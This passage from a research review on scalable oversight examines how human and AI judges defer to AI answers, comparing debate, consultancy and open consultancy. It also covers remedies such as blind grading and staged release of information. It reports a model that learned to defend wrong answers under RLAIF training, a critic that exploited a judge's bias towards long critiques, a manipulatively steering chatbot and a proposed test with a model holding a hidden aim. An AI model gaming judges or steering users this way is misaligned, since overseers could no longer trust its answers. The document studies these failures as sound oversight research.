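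All the judges would first study 20 of the system's past answers to Lojban questions, 15 of them right. Half of the judges would see answers that reveal a habit, such as always translating *klaku* as "cry", that lets them predict the system's answers to later questions. The other half would see equally accurate answers that don't help them predict later ones. On the test questions, half of each group would see the system's answer. The table shows how confident judges should be in that answer before any research, assuming that they start at 50%, know the system is right 75% of the time, and are 90% sure of their prediction if they can predict its answer.

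| | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judges can't guess it | 50% | 75% |
| Judges can guess it | 70% | 75% |

The 70% is a weighted average. There is a 90% chance that the system chose the answer the judge expects, which would justify 75% confidence, and a 10% chance that it chose the other, which would justify 25%. Judges who can guess the answer well should therefore shift their confidence almost as far as those who see it, and only a larger shift would be evidence of bias.

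Each judge would give a probability at this point, then read the same set of documents about the question and give a second probability. The documents should change everyone's log-odds by the same amount, whatever they believed beforehand. If judges who had only guessed the answer moved further towards it than judges who couldn't guess it, expectation must have distorted how they weighed the evidence. If those two groups moved equally far, but judges who saw the answer moved further towards it, hiding the answer would be worthwhile. The experiment would need many questions that the system got wrong, so that a few unusual ones couldn't determine the result.

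Lojban questions can't show whether a model's skill at other things makes evaluators trust its claim to be aligned. To test that, researchers could train two equally capable versions of a model, one with a hidden aim, and give each evaluator transcripts of one version's behaviour. Half of the evaluators, chosen at random, would also learn how well their version does on medical and legal questions. No evaluator would see the model claim to be aligned. Both versions would do equally well on those questions, so the scores wouldn't help evaluators tell which version they had. If evaluators who knew the scores were more confident than the others that the version with the hidden aim was aligned, they would be trusting it for a reason unrelated to its aims.

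## What the judge knows in consultancy and debate

In a debate, an AI system can argue for both answers to a question without revealing which one it would have given. If the judge can't guess which one that is, neither exposure nor expectation should influence the verdict. Recchia and colleagues call these conditions ideal if the judge also starts out neutral. Other ways of using an AI adviser reveal more to the judge, and how well debate compares with them depends heavily on what they reveal.

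### Four ways to advise a judge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared four arrangements for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a judge uses each one for the Lojban sentence about the funeral.

In consultancy, a coin flip decides whether the adviser must argue for A or B. The adviser makes its case, the judge asks questions, and after a fixed number of rounds the judge chooses an answer. Because the side is assigned at random, a judge who hears a case for A does not learn which answer the system would have given.

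In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, and the session is otherwise the same. A judge who hears a case for A therefore knows that the system prefers A. Most people who ask a chatbot a question are in this position, as were the participants in the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues.

In debate, one copy of the system argues for A and another argues for B. Each copy can read the other's earlier speeches and rebut them. The judge hears the best case the system can make for each answer but doesn't know which one the system itself would give.

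In open debate, the system first chooses an answer, say A. One copy of the system, the protagonist, defends A, and another copy has to defend the other answer, B. If the judge isn't told which debater is the protagonist, the judge knows no more than in an ordinary debate. If the judge is told, they know the system's answer, as in open consultancy, but also hear the case against it.

A debate may reveal the system's own answer even when neither side is labelled. Every model that Kenton and colleagues tested as a debater was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer. If one debater's arguments seem weaker, a judge might guess that the system's own answer is the other one.

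### What copying the adviser is worth

In consultancy, the adviser defends A half the time when A is correct and half the time when it isn't. Its choice to defend A therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so only its arguments should affect the judge's decision. A judge who always agreed with the adviser would be right 50% of the time.

In open consultancy, a judge who always copies the system's answer is as accurate as the system. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the adviser in the main experiments by Kenton and colleagues, chose the right answer to 84% of the questions that involved no article or image. Its choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25, so a judge with no view of their own should be 84% confident in it before reading any argument.

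This difference can decide whether debate looks better than consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after a debate or a consultancy session, with sides assigned at random in both. We calculate from the published breakdown that consultancy judges ended up agreeing with the adviser in 84% of sessions where it was right and 63% where it was wrong. The table shows how accurate the judges would be if advisers were right more often and these rates stayed the same.

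| | Adviser right 50% of the time | Adviser right 75% of the time | Adviser right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the adviser | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Consultancy | 61% | 72% | 82% |
| Debate | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Debate beats consultancy by nine points when the adviser is right half the time, but does worse than consultancy once the adviser is right more than about 70% of the time. The judges respond to arguments in the same way however often the adviser is right. With the two better advisers, they would do best to ignore the arguments and copy the adviser's answer.

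Debate could still be the better check against wrong answers. At these rates, consultancy judges catch 37% of them, whereas debate judges would catch 70% if their accuracy didn't depend on which answer the system preferred. As with the measures of reliance discussed earlier, overall accuracy doesn't show this difference.

The calculation may make consultancy look better than it is, because a wrong answer that a system chooses is probably harder to spot than one it is assigned by coin flip. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges were less accurate when the adviser argued for its own wrong answers than when it argued for wrong answers in general. They suspect that the questions the adviser got wrong were harder than average.

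### The dispute over the coin flip

In 2024, Fabien Roger objected to using consultancy with random assignment as the baseline for debate. He named his alternative open consultancy. As Recchia and colleagues describe it, a model picks a side and justifies it, an evaluator estimates the probability that this side is correct, and the model is trained with that probability as its reward. Later researchers often use the name for only the first two steps, but Roger argued that the training matters because it makes open consultancy a stronger baseline.

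Roger argued that someone who wants useful answers from an expert they don't trust should compare debate with the best alternative. Nobody with that goal would make the expert defend a wrong answer half the time. Debate may beat that arrangement and still be worse than asking the expert for its answer.

A researcher who had worked on the earlier debate experiments agreed that nobody should use random assignment in practice, but defended it as a way to measure how much a judge learns from a method. If a system is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% just by deferring to it, which makes it hard to detect what debate or consultancy adds. When the adviser's side is assigned at random, it gives the judge no information about which answer is right, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the judge's own knowledge or from the session.

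The same researcher pointed out that debate can also let the system choose its answer. A model trained through debate would learn to pick the answer it expected to win with, so open consultancy should be compared with open debate. Roger accepted this, as well as the use of random assignment for working out how to improve debate. But he still thought that on some tasks, the reasoning that leads a model to its own answer is much better evidence than arguments written for an assigned side.

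The coin flip therefore works for studying how well judges evaluate arguments, but not for deciding which method to adopt. It also can't show whether knowing the system's answer biases a judge, because the judge never learns that answer. For this reason, Recchia and colleagues let their judges consult a system that was usually right.

The defender of random assignment also recognised that judges may stop paying attention once a system becomes fairly trustworthy. One suggestion was to have people supervise mainly the cases where the system tends to fail, which would bring its accuracy on those cases back towards 50%. But the judges would need to know that the cases were chosen this way, or they would keep relying on the system's overall record.

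### What the 2023 and 2024 experiments compared

The early experiments used stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. According to Kenton and colleagues, the first experiment used human debaters and only one or two turns, and it did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that debate between skilled humans helped judges, but debate between copies of GPT-4 did not. Khan and colleagues (2024) got positive results with AI debaters for both human and AI judges.

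The debaters in these experiments could quote from a text that the judge hadn't seen, so debate may have helped partly by delivering evidence. That is useful, but the experiments don't show that a judge who has all the facts can follow a dispute about surgery.

According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues also found that stronger consultants got judges to agree with them more often and made the judges less accurate. The coin flip partly explains this, because a stronger consultant argues better but still defends the wrong answer half the time. If it had chosen its own answers, it would also have been right more often, and judges might have become more accurate by agreeing with it more.

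Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, and replaced human judges with AI judges of varying ability. Debate beat randomly assigned consultancy on all nine. But when there was no hidden text, AI judges usually did about as well answering alone as with debate. Debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate, had no clear effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the debater, less accurate. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy may therefore come from the way one-sided cases for wrong answers mislead judges in consultancy.

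The researchers reused existing sessions for open consultancy and open debate. They asked the adviser model each question directly to find which answer it preferred. For open consultancy, they selected the consultancy sessions in which the model had happened to defend that answer. For open debate, they labelled the debater that had defended it as the protagonist.

The researchers' first published figures for open consultancy were wrong. Roger had remarked that weak AI judges would have scored higher by trusting the adviser. When the researchers checked their code, they found that it had selected sessions by the judge model's preferred answer instead of the adviser's. Correcting this raised the weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy to roughly the adviser's own, which was higher than the judges' accuracy in open debate.

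The paper's second version, from July 2024, is consistent with the correction and describes selecting sessions by the adviser's answer. On questions with a hidden article, AI judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other questions, the weaker AI judges also did better in open consultancy, and the strongest did about equally well in both.

In open consultancy, AI judges accepted the adviser's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were slightly less accurate than in consultancy when the system had chosen correctly, but much more accurate when it had not. A developer who used their verdicts for training would therefore reinforce fewer of the system's mistakes with debate than with consultancy.

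The researchers selected the sessions afterwards, so the AI judges could not have known that some advisers were defending their own choice. The judges' readiness to agree therefore can't have come from trust in that choice. The comparison shows how hearing one side differs from hearing two, but not how knowing which side the system prefers affects the judge.

### Arguments for both answers from a trusted system

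Recchia and colleagues tested a simple form of debate with people who knew that the model was usually right. This preliminary experiment came before the one in which judges researched answers online. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. The method section names GPT-3.5 as the model, although the introduction to the experiment mentions GPT-4. The model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

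Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. They spent about seven minutes on each question. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen half also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Everyone had a button that put the original question to the model, so even those who read both arguments could find out its own view.

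| | Arguments for both answers | No arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final verdicts | 73% | 69% |
| Average movement towards the model's answer, in log-odds | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

The model alone scored 75%. Participants who didn't see the arguments scored significantly lower. Those who saw them also scored lower, but that gap could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the arguments improved accuracy overall.

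The arguments reduced how far people moved towards the model's answer. Participants initially gave that answer a probability of about 53%. By the odds rule, learning the answer of a system with 75% accuracy should raise this to 77%. If both groups started at 53%, those who read the arguments ended at about 77%, close to what the model's record alone would justify, and those who didn't ended at about 85%. Participants weren't told the exact accuracy and also learned things from their conversations, so the 85% figure doesn't prove that the second group deferred too much.

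In an exploratory analysis, participants who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model's answer was wrong. The arguments may simply have made them more cautious, since the effect on movement towards right answers was not detectably different from the effect on movement towards wrong ones. General caution would be less useful with a more accurate system.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities people gave and the truth, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. It was significantly worse in the group that read the arguments, which the researchers interpret as worse calibration. This is puzzling because that group was at least as accurate and, on average, less drawn to the model's answer. Two well-written opposing arguments might have made some people much too confident while barely moving others, a difference that averages can hide.

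The conversations themselves seem to have helped people recognise some errors. Across both groups, participants moved 1.51 in log-odds towards right answers and 0.80 towards wrong ones, whereas a 75% accuracy record would justify a move of about 1.10 in either case. Judges in the main experiment moved about 1.26 towards wrong answers, by the earlier estimate.

Participants rejected the model's wrong answer in 72 of 192 cases. The researchers read these conversations and found that in 20 of them, the model had itself argued for the correct answer. In another 12, participants had entered an answer by mistake, used outside help, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about one in five of all 192 cases, participants exposed the wrong answer through questioning, either by getting the model to contradict itself or by piecing together the right answer from what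 it told them.

Two-sided arguments could plausibly reduce excessive trust, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do. Each participant saw only one wrong answer, and the most encouraging result came from a test the researchers had not planned. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) used a similar method called double consultancy, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. Recchia and colleagues note that it was the strongest alternative to debate in that study.

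### Judges who already hold a view

A judge may favour an answer because a trusted system gave it or because they already believed it. In the odds calculation, the judge's existing opinion sets the odds before the system answers, and trust in the system sets the likelihood ratio of its answer. A judge may be convinced that masks don't work and distrust AI completely, or have no opinion about masks and trust AI completely. An experiment with randomly assigned advisers can test how opinions affect judges, but it is little help in studying trust in the system's own answer.

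Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter aerosols less well than surgical masks. They gave an initial verdict, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then gave a final verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

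| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate led to significantly higher final accuracy than consultancy, both overall and among judges with mainstream views. The 4.7-point advantage among sceptical judges could be due to chance.

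Sceptical judges were almost as accurate as the others to begin with, so a person's general attitude to the pandemic was evidently a poor predictor of how they would judge a particular claim. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether debate can correct people whose opinions lead them to judge claims wrongly.

Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct verdicts. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right verdict to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Among judges who were confident but wrong at first, 33% switched to the right verdict after debate and 42% after consultancy, but the group was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

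When the consultant opposed a judge's initial verdict, the judge switched in 75% of sessions where the consultant was right and gave up a correct verdict in 51% of those where it was wrong. Rahman and colleagues suggest that judges often resisted a consultant who contradicted them, but these figures show that judges often yielded too. A judge who took the consultant's assigned side for GPT-4o's own opinion would have had some reason to follow it.

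In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tried to make judges' existing beliefs matter more. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, so that a judge with a false belief about the general topic would tend to favour the false statement. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with research into them. About half of the judges started with a true general belief and half with a false one.

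In the study, 507 participants each judged one question in one of five versions of the experiment. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 were the debaters and consultants. In the basic debate version, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a randomly assigned consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 correct verdicts among 92 judges before the debate and 53 after it. Because this group started below 50%, a debate that left every judge guessing would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. With so few judges, the final score isn't clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's final score. The debate group also happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve.

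Combining judges' verdicts produced higher accuracy. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and counted votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after a debate did not improve accuracy, so it may be better to collect their verdicts separately.

In both studies, the researchers assigned the sides, so neither shows whether debate still works when judges know which answer a trusted system prefers. Researchers could test this by running open debates and telling half of the judges, truthfully, which debater is defending the system's own answer and how often the system is right. If those judges caught fewer wrong answers than the others, debate's success would depend partly on judges not having this information.

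### When debate helps an AI judge

Developers may use debate with an AI judge instead of a person, as most recent experiments do. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, neither debater had an assigned side. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether to agree with the solution. A weaker AI judge then said whether the solution was correct. The judge therefore knew the system's answer and whether the critic agreed with it. In the open consultancy used for comparison, the judge heard only the proposer.

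The researchers scored the judge separately on right and wrong answers because a judge that accepts everything can look accurate. In their example, a judge accepts every answer from a proposer that is right 60.8% of the time, so the judge's verdicts are also 60.8% accurate. Its F1 score for identifying right answers is 2 × 0.608 / 1.608 = 0.756, because it finds all of them but also accepts many wrong ones. Its F1 score for identifying wrong answers is zero, because it finds none. The average of the two scores, called macro-F1, is 0.378.

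Macro-F1 can favour a judge that splits its verdicts evenly, even if it is guessing. To address this, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), a later account with added mathematics problems, uses another measure. This is the share of right answers a judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is zero for any judge that guesses. On this measure, debate still beat consultancy where the researchers had originally reported a benefit.

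The table gives the macro-F1 scores from that account. "Answer only" means the judge saw the proposer's solution without any further defence of it.

| Task | Debaters and AI judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
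| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as helpful in five of the eight rows. On mathematics, however, every judge did worse after seeing the proposer's defence than after seeing the solution alone. For the gpt-oss pair, debate only reversed that drop. As in the argument over the coin flip, debate can come out ahead because the method it is compared with makes judges worse.

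In the original experiments on code and logic, debate helped three of five pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions, a mistake that is more harmful in training than rejecting right ones. The share of wrong solutions these judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in consultancy, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed.

Debate helped only in pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In those pairs, judges also usually checked the critic's claims themselves. In the two pairs that did not benefit, judges tended to summarise what the critic wrote instead. Elasky and colleagues present this pattern as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

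Even the successful judges may not have been judging independently. Their scores were within three points of the critic's, as would be expected if they were copying it. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because the critic made its mistakes on harder problems, but in their later account, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably rubber-stamping the critic's verdicts. If so, debate may improve the verdicts by leading the judge to defer to a more accurate critic instead of the proposer, without making the judge better at checking either one.

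On code and logic, a single critique helped the judge about as much as a full debate with further rounds of argument, and it took less work.

The AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues also had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. These judges probably knew many of the facts already, so a debate could do little except confirm their answer or persuade them to change it.

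None of these experiments trained the debaters, although training is one of the main purposes of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution, a setup close to Roger's original version of open consultancy. As training continued, the judge accepted more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. Roger had wondered whether an adviser trained to be convincing would learn to defend wrong answers. This model did, although the experiment can't show whether it knew they were wrong. Anyone who kept relying on the model's peak accuracy would have trusted its later answers too much.

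When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones stayed stable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded only correct answers. Training with the critic also changed the model more slowly, because the researchers lowered the learning rate and spent half of the training on the critic's role. The slower change may have delayed the decline in the judge's ability, but it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak in the model's accuracy.

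The critic could also mislead the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real mistake.

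## Ways to reduce inappropriate deference

Debate lets the judge hear a second side. Other remedies work at different steps between the question and the verdict, and a remedy for one step may not fix a problem at another. For example, a pause won't help a judge who has nothing to check the answer against.

| Step | What can go wrong | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the AI's answer | The judge knows it before forming a view. | Judge-first order, blind grading, staged release of information |
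| Examining the evidence | The judge skips it or looks only for support. | Pauses, prompts, explanations, payment for accuracy |
| Weighing the evidence | The judge has heard only one side. | Reasons against the answer, debate |
| Giving the verdict | Rejecting takes more work than accepting. | Equal effort for both verdicts |

A remedy that only makes judges warier will lead them to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so researchers need to test any remedy on both kinds of answer.

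### Making the judge stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are features of a procedure that make people think before they continue. They began in fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and rules requiring doctors to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. In one version, people were asked to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, which is judge-first order.

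People relied less on wrong recommendations with these versions than with simple explanations of the AI's advice. The benefit was mainly to people high in "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. But users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most (*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, 2024).

Forcing doesn't always work. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Forcing may therefore help least the people who are least inclined to check an answer without it.

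Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, interrupted people only when they seemed likely to defer, because interrupting every verdict would be slow. Each participant worked through 30 problems. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

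People's ratings of their trust in the AI predicted whether they accepted its answer on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

In one experiment, people whose trust was above 8 accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when they had to wait ten seconds between seeing its answer and giving their own. The sum of over-reliance and under-reliance also fell, so they hadn't just become more likely to reject every answer. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help.

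Srinivasan and Thomason's evidence for pauses is weak. They tested pauses only on science questions, with about 30 people per condition, and show the size of the effect only in a graph. They also compared people only at moments of high trust. A pause might change who reports high trust later, so the groups may not have stayed comparable.

The method would also be hard to use in AI oversight. Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't reliably predict people's trust from how they used the AI, so a developer would have to keep asking people how much they trust it. Their participants could also adjust their trust because they learned the right answer every time, which a judge working beyond their own knowledge would not.

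### Prompts and warnings

A prompt can direct the judge's thinking as well as delay the verdict. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group clicked a button to proceed.

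People who were asked about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who were asked the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. No two groups differed significantly in how often they rejected sound drafts. Asking about assumptions therefore worked better than asking the what-if question, but it may not work better than giving no prompt.

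A further analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict even this. In it, the assumptions prompt cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no prompt (an odds ratio of 0.45). However, all four groups rank in exactly the opposite order from the unadjusted results, and the difference between tasks with and without errors is also reversed. Both reversals would occur if the researchers had accidentally set up the statistical model to predict inaccurate feedback, in which case the analysis would support the assumptions prompt. Someone would need to check the data to settle this.

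The prompts didn't make the work feel significantly harder. Participants considered the what-if prompt more helpful, even though people who received it accepted flawed drafts most often. Relying on users' ratings would have led a designer to a poor choice, as in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

Asking people to write down their thoughts may add little to a simple warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them. For instance, it might praise one hotel although the alternative was cheaper and had better reviews. A separate AI system watched the conversation and warned some participants when it detected steering.

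| Protection | Steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Warning | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the simple warning made a statistically significant difference compared with no protection. The required reply took extra effort and had no detectable benefit, though with about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small one. These percentages cover only manipulative suggestions, so they can't show whether the warnings also made people less likely to accept good ones.

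Warning a judge about wrong answers requires a system that can detect them. On questions beyond the judge's knowledge, a system that could do this reliably would already be doing most of the judging.

### Explanations and reasons against the answer

Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though they are meant to make the evidence easier to examine. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which explanations led people to accept more recommendations, including incorrect ones. They also cite five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

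If an AI system answers a question about a forty-page contract and points to the clause that settles it, the judge can check the answer by reading one clause instead of forty pages. The explanation in the Lojban case saves much less work. To check what the system claimed about *klaku* and *krixa*, the judge has to look up both words, which is also how they would answer the question without help. Explanations may therefore help least on the questions where judges most need help, unless the system can divide its answer into parts that are easy to check.

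Srinivasan and Thomason also tested explanations matched to people's trust. People saw a few sentences supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and one or two reasons the answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of explanation. The ranges in the table cover science questions with an AI that stated its confidence accurately, science questions with an overconfident AI, and medical diagnosis.

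| | Support for the answer, when trust was low | Reasons against the answer, when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | Fell by 13–31% | Not reported as a range |
| Wrong answers accepted | Not reported as a range | Fell by 10–23% |
| Sum of the two error rates | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

Showing the explanations every time worked less well. Doctors became less accurate when they always saw explanations supporting the AI's answer. People who trusted the overconfident AI did worse when they always saw reasons against its answers than when they saw no explanations.

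Reasons against an answer may make people more accurate as well as more cautious. In at least one setting, the sum of the rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones must have fallen by more than the rate of accepting wrong answers alone, so people also rejected fewer right answers. Perhaps GPT-4o's objections to right answers were weaker than its objections to wrong ones, and people noticed. If so, the objections worked much like two-sided arguments, by giving people information about the question.

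### Payment and effort

Offering to pay for accuracy, which should encourage judges to examine the evidence more carefully, made no meaningful difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures. They offered half of the workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate 10%. These workers accepted about as many wrong values and rejected about as many right ones as the others, and their overall accuracy was similar.

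This incentive was weak, worth only 7.5 pence to the average worker. But a much larger bonus of $15 for each correct verdict, in the second wave of the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, didn't noticeably raise accuracy either, although the researchers hadn't assigned it at random. Beck and colleagues cite some earlier studies of paid labelling in which payment for performance increased engagement and others in which it had no effect. They also suggest that their workers may already have been trying hard, in which case more money wouldn't have given them the knowledge they lacked.

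Employers can also change how much work each verdict takes. The workers who had to type in a correct value for every rejection accepted more wrong values than the others, but also rejected fewer right ones. Removing that requirement would therefore make judges more willing to reject answers, but no better at telling which ones are wrong. Asking for a short reason after either verdict might balance the effort, but would slow down every approval.

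### Blind grading

People can't defer to an answer they haven't seen and can't guess. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a blog post, contrasts two ways of using people to check an AI judge. In one, the AI judge scores an output and a person corrects any score they disagree with. In the other, people grade a separate set of outputs without seeing a machine's score, and developers adjust the AI judge until it agrees well enough with the people's grades.

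Blind grading prevents anchoring on the AI judge's scores, but it is slow and the results vary. Two graders may interpret the same instructions differently or overlook different things, and each may change their criteria as they see more outputs.

Developers can grade a random sample this way instead of every question. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a system with 75% accuracy answers 10,000 two-option questions, and judges who see its answers approve 82.5% of them. The developer gives 400 randomly chosen questions to judges who don't see the answers, and these judges choose the same option as the system 70% of the time. The margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so the 12.5-point gap is clear evidence that seeing the answers raises approval. With only 100 questions, the margin would be about nine points. If each question takes 20 minutes, grading 400 takes about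 133 hours, compared with more than 3,300 for all 10,000.

The gap between blind and non-blind grades doesn't show which approvals were mistakes, because blind graders make mistakes too. Developers therefore need blind graders who can answer the questions themselves or have enough time to find the answers.

Some outputs, such as essays, have no single answer to hide. For these, the blog post recommends that experts decide what information a good response needs before a particular response can influence them, and that an AI system then search the outputs for that information. But the post's author is developing methods of this kind and doesn't report an experiment comparing them with ordinary blind grading.

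### Releasing information in stages

Forensic examiners eventually have to see a suspect's fingerprint to compare it with the one from the crime scene. Dror and colleagues therefore proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. They can revise the first analysis afterwards, but only within limits, and they have to document the changes.

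A version for AI answers could have four stages:

1. The judge reads the question and any source material, then records an answer and a probability.
2. The judge sees the documents and quotations that the AI system found, but not its conclusion, and records a new probability.
3. The judge sees the system's answer and reasoning, and records a third probability.
4. The judge sees the system's track record and any earlier reviewers' verdicts, and gives a final probability.

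The developer could use the first probability as an independent check on the system and the last as the judge's best estimate. The study by Jain and colleagues gives some support for the second stage, since seeing only the AI judge's search results and quotations helped people until they had more practice. The whole sequence would take longer than a single verdict, and none of the experiments described here tests it.

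The procedure fits some tasks better than others. A crime-scene print exists separately from any suspect, but when an AI system writes a program, the program itself is what the judge has to assess. The judge can still write tests before reading the program. The developer can also withhold information that the judge doesn't need at first, such as the system's claim that the program works or a colleague's approval of it.

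### Replacing the person with an AI judge

Earlier verdicts can sway AI judges too. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, they also told the models that the text was a revision and gave its previous score, which they had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores in this condition. The largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate also fell by 22 percentage points.

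Nothing in the models' input showed that the earlier scores were random, so some change in their own scores could have been reasonable. But an AI judge that treats an earlier score as evidence should usually respond more to a 1 than to a 3.9. GPT-4.1 responded about equally to both on one piece of creative writing, but on a summary it gave lower scores when the earlier score was lower.

The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 on a practical task, checking 441 items from a system that screens messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older model had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these mistakes (22%) when it didn't see the old label and 25 (11%) when it did. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this relative fall as blocking 48% of corrections. The older model had labelled the other 219 items correctly, but the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each. Of the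 167 that it had judged correctly without a label, it changed 17 (10%) to the wrong label.

The researchers also tested two extra instructions, one to reason step by step and one to disregard any earlier verdict.

| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Old mistakes corrected, without and with the wrong label | Accuracy on the other items, without and with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% |
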